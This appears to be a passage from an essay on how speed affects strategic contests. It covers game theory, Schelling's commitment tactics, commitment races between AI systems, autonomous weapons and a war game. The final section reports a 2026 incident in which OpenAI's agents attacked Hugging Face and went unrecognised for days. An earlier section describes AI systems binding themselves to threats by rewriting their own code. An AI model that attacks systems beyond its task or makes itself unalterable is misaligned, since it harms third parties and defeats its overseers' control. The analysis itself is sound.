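Here, the hurried bidders paid less than the unhurried ones. In both cases they knew roughly what they wanted to pay, but the clock changed how hard it was to hold out for a lower price, so the result isn't evidence that people think better in a rush. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a person would experience a one-second step as almost 17 minutes. If it disliked waiting as much as people do, it might stop the clock early and overpay, although it could also do something else while it waited.

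Reaction time would start to matter if the clock ran much faster. If the price fell ten times a second, a bidder with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds who waited to see the right price would stop the clock about two steps too late, and another bidder could easily take the item before then.

### Drawing second

In Westerns, the hero often waits for the villain to draw, then shoots first. The physicist Niels Bohr is said to have suggested that the hero wins because reacting is faster than deciding to act. Welchman and colleagues (2010) tested this idea by having pairs of people race to press a series of buttons. Either player could start, and the other then had to respond.

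The same person moved about 10 percent faster when reacting than when starting. This was also true when people played against a computer, so copying the opponent's movements can't be the explanation. But the person who reacts also starts later, and the faster movement makes up for that only if:

0.1 × time to make the movement > reaction delay

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a hero who waits for an equally quick villain to draw could win only if the movement lasted more than two seconds. Drawing a gun doesn't take that long, so the hero should expect to lose.

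Faster thinking would help the hero less than one might expect. The faster fencer in the earlier example needed 92 milliseconds to see a thrust and decide on the parry. Even if the hero reacted that quickly, the movement would have to last more than 0.92 seconds for the reactive advantage to make up for the delay. When both players' arms are equally fast, going first is usually better. Waiting helps when the reply depends on what the opponent does, as in fencing, but not when both players will do the same thing anyway.

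### From a short clock to a fast rival

A faster rival can create the same pressure as an experimenter's deadline. The slower bidder in the race for the contract, for instance, had only an hour for a ten-hour job. A person in that position will probably cut corners much as a hurried student or chess player does, though someone experienced in such bids will probably do less badly. But a fast rival doesn't always reduce the time available. In timed chess, a person has as long to think against a very fast opponent as against a slow one.

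In the chess studies, thinking time fell by a factor of roughly 6 to somewhat more than 20. None of the experiments put people against rivals thousands of times faster, and their results would be a poor guide to such a contest. A thousandth of the usual three minutes per move is 0.18 seconds, which is shorter than a simple human reaction. Yet a grandmaster moving at that speed would make only about 17 blunders in 1,000 moves if blunders kept rising by 13 percent with every halving of the time.

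## What the slower side can do

A person with a fifth of a second to move gains little by trying harder. The slower side usually does better by changing the terms of the contest, such as who has to move first.

### Going first and going second

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the table, the slower driver's points come first and the faster driver's second.

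| | Faster driver swerves | Faster driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Slower driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Slower driver goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can tell what the other will do, the game is in equilibrium when each goes straight one time in ten, at random. They then crash once in a hundred games, and each loses an average of 0.1 points a game. But suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other can see. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other must choose between losing 1 point by swerving and losing 10 by crashing, which means the first driver to visibly commit wins.

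Matching pennies rewards the opposite. Each player puts down a coin. The faster player wins if the coins match, and the slower player wins if they differ.

| | Faster player shows heads | Faster player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Slower player shows heads | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Slower player shows tails | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

If the two players put their coins down at the same time, each can expect to win half the games. If the slower player's coin is on the table first, the faster player only has to copy it to win. Going second helps in this game, unlike in a race to draw a gun, because the right move depends on what the rival did.

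Speed lets a player choose between these roles. In chicken, a faster player can throw away its steering wheel before the other driver thinks of it. In matching pennies, it can wait to see the other player's coin and still put its own down in time. Compared with choosing blind, this raises its average payoff from −0.1 to 1 in chicken and from 0 to 1 in matching pennies.

In chicken, thinking faster doesn't help if the slower driver removed their steering wheel the night before and sent proof. If the cars are ten seconds apart, a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person has almost four months of subjective time to study the proof, but it still has to swerve. In matching pennies, the slower player can choose by tossing the coin and keep it covered. The faster player then wins only half the time, however long it thinks. So the slower side should commit early and openly when it wants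 the rival to know its move, and otherwise hide the move until the rival can no longer respond.

### When it helps not to hear

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to accept.

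A quick seller can commit herself to $19,000 before the buyer makes his bet, or she can offer the third party a small sum to release him from it. The third party has reason to accept, since he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A slower side therefore needs a commitment that a fast rival can't easily undo.

The two sides can also commit to incompatible terms. Suppose the buyer and seller bargain by post, and a commitment binds its author from the moment of signing. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling points out that someone who can't receive letters may have the advantage, as long as the other side knows it. That person can't be warned against committing, so the other side has to hold back to avoid a deadlock. The essay *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”* gives the example of two parachutists who land apart in unknown mountains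 and have to meet. One has a radio that can send but not receive. She announces where she is and waits, so the other has to do all the walking.

Threats have the same weakness. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can't work on people who can't hear it, understand it or control themselves, and that a rival who knows this will probably not make it. A fast mind might compose an ultimatum in a millisecond, but one that expires on Friday is useless against someone who opens letters once a month. This protects the slower side only if the rival knows beforehand how rarely it opens letters. Otherwise the rival may commit itself to the threat anyway, and both sides suffer.

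Being physically slow can help too. Schelling considers protesters who lie down in front of a bulldozer. Suppose the driver can stop in one second and a protester needs three seconds to get clear. When the bulldozer is two seconds away, only the driver can prevent a death, so the driver has to stop. If the protester could jump up in half a second, the driver might keep going and wait for the protester to lose his nerve.

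The tactic depends on the driver not wanting to kill anyone. More generally, being unable to hear or respond protects the slower side only from a rival that needs it to cooperate, for example by paying or surrendering. It doesn't protect against a trader who takes a stale offer, because the trader can do that without threatening anyone.

### Racing to commit

If the first commitment wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this haste can end in disaster for everyone. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, even when a rival's past malice created the choice they face. Because they choose this way, they bully others when they expect it to work and give in to credible threats.

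Take the chicken table again. Suppose both drivers rush to throw out their wheels and each is equally likely to be first, but there is a 10 percent chance that neither notices the other's wheel in time:

average score = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1

That is as bad as giving way every time, and each would have scored 0 if both had agreed to swerve. If a collision were any more likely, each would do better to give way than to race, but better still if only the other gave way.

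Even agents that want to be fair can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, before they meet, to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received. Suppose they have £100 to divide, and a rule prevents the system that uses the Nash solution from receiving more than £50. The Nash solution gives each system £50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the capped system £33.33 and the other £66.67. If each insists on the share its own solution gives it, their demands total £116.67. Each regards the other as a bully, and they end up in an all-out war that a little more thought beforehand might have prevented.

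In this argument, a commitment can count as first even if it is made later, because an agent gives in to any commitment it learns about before making its own. A fast mind is free to commit as long as it doesn't know what a slow rival will insist on. If it works that out in advance, it may have to give in, like the driver in a game of chicken who has seen the other's steering wheel fly out of the window.

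Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to see the danger and wait, because they have to balance the value of thinking longer against the value of influencing others sooner. They may therefore commit before they understand what they are doing. He answers the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats by arguing that an AI could commit far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

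The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggested that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before working out what its rival would do. Within days the author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument, though the proposal might still keep a small disagreement from becoming a disaster.

A faster mind can do more thinking than a slower rival and still commit first, so it has less need to rush. It loses this advantage against an equally fast mind, just as the fastest trading firms lose theirs when rivals buy the same equipment.

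### Doing the thinking beforehand

Organisations are usually slower than the people in them, but they can respond quickly to events they have prepared for. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in as fast as any individual could. The company may have spent months or years working out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, but it does no new thinking when the theft happens.

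Police used a similar method against threats. Schelling notes that officers carried numbered traffic tickets that they couldn't erase. If an officer wrote down the car's number before speaking to the driver, the driver could no longer talk or frighten the officer out of issuing the ticket.

A prepared response fails when something happens that nobody planned for. If ten yes-or-no facts determine the right response, there are 1,024 situations to prepare for, and with twenty, there are more than a million. Most will never come up by chance, but a fast rival can study the plan and look for a situation the plan handles badly. The slower side then has to think of something new under pressure.

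### Delays, automatic replies and reserves

The slower side can also make the faster one wait. Batch auctions do this in trading, and time locks do it for bank vaults. If nobody can open the vault before nine in the morning, a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager at midnight.

A useful delay has to be longer than the time the slower side takes to respond. Suppose a customer checks her bank account once a day, and the bank holds large transfers for 24 hours. She will always see a thief's transfer in time to cancel it. With a 12-hour hold, she would catch half of the transfers made at random times, but a thief who knows when she checks can strike just afterwards and succeed every time. A thief could also avoid the hold by making many small transfers. Longer delays are safer, but they also make honest customers wait. Somebody must also have the power to impose the delay, which is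 rarely the case between hostile countries.

When the slower side can't slow its rival, it can hand the decision to a fast machine. The Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships against missiles at close range, is an old example. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. A crew that needs 30 seconds to identify it and get permission to fire will be too late. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes the worry that as combat speeds up, even a person who only supervises such a weapon becomes a liability.

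The machine also makes its mistakes quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and vulnerability to an enemy's tricks are design problems that the operator can do little about once the weapon is in use. A rival who knows the machine's rules can try to feed it misleading signals. If both sides automate, each machine's actions can also trigger the other's, as happened with trading programs in the flash crash. No authority can pause two armies the way an exchange can pause trading.

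An automatic reply can also be a commitment. Schelling recounts a 1959 meeting at which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks into Berlin. Khrushchev said Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically". He wanted the Americans to believe that they had the last chance to avoid a war.

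A side with large enough reserves may not need to reply quickly. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and a surprise attack destroys 90. If the remaining ten could do more damage than the attacker is willing to accept, it hardly matters whether the country responds in a minute or a week. Mutual assured destruction relies on this logic, and *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) credits it with keeping an uneasy peace during the Cold War.

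Better tracking could defeat this defence by letting the attacker find and destroy 99 of the 100 missiles. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a concern among experts brought together by the research organisation RAND that faster analysis of more sensor data could convince countries their weapons are vulnerable, even if they aren't. A country that doubts its missiles would survive has a reason to launch them on the first warning, which leaves it minutes to decide instead of a week. Reserves also don't help in a contest where the first move takes the whole prize, such as a contract that goes to the first acceptable bid.

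### Boyd's loop

Military writers often assume that the faster side wins. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, expects the advantage in war to come less from the amount of force than from the tempo, reliability and coherence with which a side can produce it. Much of this thinking goes back to John Boyd, an American air force colonel who described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means using experience and habit to make sense of what one has seen. According to INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010), Boyd got the idea from studying why American F-86 fighters did better against MiG-15s in the Korean War than differences in aircraft and pilot training could fully explain.

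Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* quotes a footnote from the US Marine Corps's main manual that attributes to Boyd the claim that whoever completes the loop faster gains an advantage that grows with every cycle. Speed alone doesn't make the advantage grow. A pilot with a four-second loop completes 25 loops while a rival with a five-second loop completes 20. But the slower pilot looks again at the start of each loop, so he never acts on information more than five seconds old. His disadvantage grows only if each move by the faster pilot leaves him in a worse position or makes his next decision harder.

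Boyd's loop involves more than speed. He first defined it on paper in his last briefing, finished in January 1996, according to Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025). In that briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, Boyd (1995) says that people's skills are shaped by what they have met before, and that they need analysis and synthesis to develop new ones for unforeseen change. A side that always moves as fast as it can is easier to predict, and a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) says that relative tempo and variety of rhythm matter more than absolute speed.

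JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* makes a related criticism of using AI to shorten the loop. A side may run through its loop so fast that it loses track of what the enemy is doing, when it would have gained more by waiting for the right moment. It is also unclear whether a model of two pilots fits two armies. The British officer Jim Storr, quoted in *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020), calculated that an army division would need at least 36 hours for one loop, 12 to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster because they kept observing while they acted, and Storr concluded that there is no such loop.

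The slower side can also undermine the faster side's understanding of the situation. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* explains that uncertainty and doubt make an opponent's decisions slower and worse. Decoys are a simple way to create both. If a commander can tell real tanks from dummies only by waiting an hour to see which ones move, thinking ten times faster doesn't shorten the wait. But a rival with better sensors, or enough ammunition to shoot at everything, doesn't need to wait.

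### A war game with fast machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous weapons. Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, recounts the game move by move.

In a wargame, the United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fire without human approval, and China only watched. A Chinese AI system then ordered a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which confused the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned cargo ship. The allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of the unmanned ones. The allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied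 fleets and declared victory after they withdrew out of range. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to escalation that nobody intended. From Fukuda's account, misunderstandings that didn't require millisecond decisions seem to have mattered at least as much. The Americans didn't understand the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that destroying unmanned craft carried little risk.

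The allies mostly kept people in charge of decisions and exposed machines to danger, while China left more decisions to machines and had more people in the field. According to Fukuda, the allied approach was less likely to escalate, but it gave China the initiative. Leaving decisions to machines can therefore help a side set the pace, but it can also lead to a war that side didn't want.

The players also used the weapons' settings to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might show the other driver that he has removed his steering wheel. Such a signal works only if the opponent recognises it, and RAND warned that machines are likely to be worse than people at interpreting these signals, especially signals that a side wants to calm things down.

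This was one game, and people chose the moves for imagined machines. It shows how a crisis might get out of control, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is or how much of the danger comes from speed.

### Nine days in July

A case from 2026 gives some idea of how slowly institutions can respond. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

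The public learned of the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI took another four days to find out that its own agents were responsible, which was too late to stop the attack. An attacker doesn't have to act within microseconds to finish before an institution responds.

We can't tell from the dates how much of the delay was spent thinking, which faster investigators could have shortened, and how much was spent waiting for records or approvals. Human intruders can go unnoticed for days too, so the dates don't show that the agents succeeded because they thought fast. Hugging Face may well have noticed the attack before it told the public. But any defence that relied on OpenAI recognising its own agents would have come too late, while an automatic limit on what the agents could reach might have worked on the first day.
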